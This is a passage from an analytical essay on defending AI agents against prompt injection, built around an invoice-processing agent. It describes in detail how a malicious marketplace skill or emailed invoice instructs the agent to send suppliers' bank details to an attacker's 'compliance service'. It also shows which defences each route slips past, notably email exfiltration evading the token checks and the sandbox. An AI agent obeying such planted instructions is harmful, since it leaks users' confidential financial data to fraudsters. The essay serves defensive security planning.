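The marketplace's scanner examines the skill's full text. Pattern rules for malicious code match nothing because the skill contains no code. A scanner with a language model can compare the instruction with the skill's purpose, but validating account details is a plausible part of paying invoices, so the scanner passes the skill.

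The company's software then checks the signature. The check succeeds because the attacker published the skill and signed these exact files. It would block the skill only if the company limited the publishers it accepts to a short list.

When the bookkeeper asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, the model's context contains that request and the skill's instructions. The bookkeeper chose to install the skill, so the model has good reason to follow those instructions. Nothing in the context shows who runs the compliance service. The email that worked on ChatGPT half the time used much the same pretext. The agent proposes a web request containing the account details.

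A gateway checks each tool call against the agent's tokens. The tokens allow the agent to read invoices, look up suppliers, draft payments and send email, but not to contact an unknown website, so the gateway refuses the call. That would normally end the attack, unless an administrator had given the agent a token for general web requests, perhaps for another task.

The data-flow check has a record that the account details came from the accounting software and that only the bank and the supplier may receive them. The compliance service is neither, so the check blocks the request or asks the bookkeeper. Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, as CaMeL does, would not be enough here, because the skill counts as trusted and the planning model would include the harmful step in its plan.

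If the software asks for confirmation, a good prompt shows the full address and the account numbers. The bookkeeper might refuse, but they installed the skill and may think the law requires the step, so approval seems quite likely.

After approval, the request reaches the sandbox's proxy. The proxy's allowlist contains the accounting and mail services but not the compliance service, so it blocks the connection. This works only if the web tool runs inside the sandbox.

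The token check, the data-flow check and the sandbox can each stop this attack without anyone recognising the compliance service as a fraud. The tool calls they refuse can also be evidence of an attack. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice one early.

### Changing the source and the exit

In a second version, the skill is harmless and the attacker emails an invoice that contains the instruction. The scanner and the signature check correctly pass the skill, but neither examines the invoice. Even a strict list of approved publishers makes no difference. A classifier that screens incoming mail could partly replace the scanner.

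Two other defences work better than before. The agent is more likely to ignore an instruction in an invoice than one in an installed skill. If a planning model writes its program before anyone opens the invoice, nothing would lead it to include a compliance step. The token check and the sandbox work as before, because the data would still go to an unknown website.

In a third version, the skill is malicious again, but it tells the agent to copy each supplier's acknowledgement, with the account details, to a compliance mailbox. The task needs email, so the agent has a token for sending it and the allowlist includes the mail service. The token check and the sandbox therefore both allow the emails, and the log contains no failed call to investigate.

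The token check would work again if the token allowed email only to known suppliers. Someone would then have to approve each new supplier's address, and an attacker who was already a supplier could still receive the data. The data-flow check still works if its policy covers every recipient, including anyone copied in. User confirmation becomes weaker because the confirmation request looks like the dozens of acknowledgements the bookkeeper has already approved.

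| Defence | Malicious skill, data sent to a website | Malicious invoice, data sent to a website | Malicious skill, data sent by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component scan | May catch the skill | No effect | May catch the skill |
| Signature check | Works only with a list of approved publishers | No effect | Works only with a list of approved publishers |
| Agent's judgement | May refuse | More likely to refuse | May refuse |
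| Token check | Blocks, unless a token covers web requests | Blocks, unless a token covers web requests | No effect, unless the token limits recipients |
| Data-flow check | Blocks or asks the user | Blocks or asks the user | Blocks or asks, if the policy covers every recipient |
| User confirmation | May catch it | May catch it | Less likely to catch it |
| Sandbox | Blocks the website | Blocks the website | No effect |

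### Residual risk

An attack succeeds only if every defence in its path misses it. Let M₁, M₂, M₃ and M₄ be misses by the scanner, the agent, the token check and the sandbox. The chance that the attack succeeds is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁, M₂) × P(M₄ | M₁, M₂, M₃)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent follows an instruction that the scanner has already missed, and so on.

If the miss rates are 0.10 for the scanner, 0.35 for the agent, 0.2 for the token check and 0.1 for the sandbox, their product is 0.0007, or seven successes in 10,000 attempts. These rates are illustrative, not measured. The formula leaves out the signature check because an attacker who signs the skill always passes it. It also assumes that the company has no data-flow check or confirmation prompt.

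If the data leaves by email, the token check and the sandbox miss every attack, so their miss rates become 1. The result is then 0.035, fifty times higher.

| Attack (illustrative miss rates) | Scanner | Agent | Token check | Sandbox | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill, website | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| Malicious invoice, website | 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
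| Malicious skill, email | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Malicious invoice, email | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

For simplicity, the agent's miss rate stays the same throughout, although it should be lower for invoices. When a malicious invoice gets the agent to send data out by email, the agent's judgement is the only remaining defence. The GitHub leak followed the same pattern.

Adding a data-flow check with an illustrative miss rate of 0.05 would reduce the 0.35 to 0.0175. Adding a confirmation prompt instead would reduce the 0.35 only to about 0.30 if people approved the email as often as Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

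Testing each defence separately and multiplying the results often underestimates an attack's chance of success, because the attacks that a scanner misses tend to be the most plausible ones, which are also more likely to mislead the agent. If the agent follows 35% of all attacks but 80% of those that pass the scanner, the original attack's estimated chance of success rises from 0.0007 to 0.0016. Attackers also choose their route. An attacker who knows that the agent can send email has little reason to try a website, so averaging the risks of the two routes would understate the danger.

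Podala Narasimha designs for an attacker who already controls the agent's tool calls, so the agent's miss rate is set to 1 and doesn't have to be estimated. The chance of success then becomes 0.002 for the original attack, 0.1 for the malicious skill that uses email, and 1 for the malicious invoice that uses email. The company would need another defence against the invoice attack.

### A customer-service worker with capped refunds

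OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker. Some customers will deceive the worker, so other systems cap each customer's refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human worker would have in a similar situation, then giving the agent the same ones.

A cap works well for the invoice agent's payments. The company can let the agent draft payments but have the bank enforce a daily limit, which holds however convincing the attacker is. A cap is less useful for confidential data, because one email can contain every supplier's account number and the company can't get the information back.

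The comparison is also weaker when copies of one agent work for millions of people. A fraudster has to persuade human workers one at a time, and a story that fools one may not fool the next, but text that misleads one copy of an agent is likely to mislead many. If each of a million accounts has a $100 cap and an attack succeeds against 1% of them, the attacker could collect $1 million without exceeding any cap.

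Shared defences also concentrate the losses. Suppose a million agents would install the invoice skill if the marketplace listed it, and each would face the attack once. With a 0.0007 chance of success per agent, the expected number of successful attacks is 700. But the marketplace scans the skill once for everyone, so there is a 90% chance that no attacks succeed and a 10% chance that about 7,000 do.

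A retailer can limit total refunds because it runs the refund system. Personal agents use many banks and mail services, and no single one can add up the losses. The agent's maker is better placed to, because it can look for the same attack across accounts and update every copy at once, which no employer can do with human staff, but to detect the pattern it has to monitor its users' activity. OpenAI's comparison is therefore a good argument for limiting what a misled agent can do, but a cap on each account also needs a limit or an alarm that covers all accounts.

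### Who should do what

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, treats security as a shared responsibility and divides the work as follows.

| Group | Role in the brief |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate likely uses, defend against prompt injection and help others add safeguards |
| Deployers, who offer the agent to users | Sandbox it, limit its access, monitor it, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate |
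| Providers of tools and agent software | The brief defines this group but gives it no specific duties |
| Third parties, such as merchants | They "may be able to detect" what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Choose the agent's tasks and permissions |

In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. It makes developers and vendors mainly responsible for checking third-party components. They should keep a registry of trusted components and restrict agents to approved tools and versions.

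Neither document makes clear who should have checked the invoice skill, which the bookkeeper found on a marketplace. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools that still let users add their own. It suggests testing any tool from outside the directory in a sandbox before giving it real data, but doesn't say who should do this.

The two documents also disagree about which tasks to give an agent. The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out work with suppliers' bank details. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that more skilled and risk-tolerant users may choose agents for sensitive or high-stakes work, and asks deployers to weigh security against usability. David C says that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation.

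The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job is done. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but lists it as an open research question, because people often want agents for recurring work such as updating a calendar every day. The invoice agent runs every morning, so somebody would have to renew its access each time or automate the renewal.

The joint guidance also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. The Frontier Model Forum supports confirmation for high-stakes actions but warns that confirmation prompts may create "the illusion of oversight" if people just click through them.

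More recent government documents leave much of this unsettled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, which Infosecurity Magazine describes in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, to name who is responsible for an agent's operations, and to be able to halt the agent immediately. According to ICAEW, the advice is for system designers and operators in organisations of all sizes. Formal guidance will eventually replace it.

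In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. This voluntary advice covers incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, and may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its definition of a "control incident" includes only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes the invoice attack, in which the attacker wrote the instruction.

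NIST is still working on common terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), published on 9 November, is a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations meant to inform later practice guides. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

### The cost of using every defence

The joint guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices. A small company could not carry out all of them for one invoice agent, and would depend on its vendor for most. Even the seven defences in the example need continuing work. Somebody has to choose publishers, write token and data-flow policies, maintain the allowlist, answer prompts and read the logs. Podala Narasimha adds that policies spread across several tools can become inconsistent over time, so an organisation also has to test for this.

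The restrictions also make the agent less useful. If it can email only known suppliers, it can't acknowledge a new supplier's first invoice without help. Approval prompts delay payments. The agencies accept these drawbacks and tell organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent.

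The best first defence for the invoice company would probably be to limit who the agent can email. The accounting software already has a list of suppliers' addresses, and the limit would apply whether the instruction came from a skill or an invoice. The company would need to prevent the agent from changing that list.
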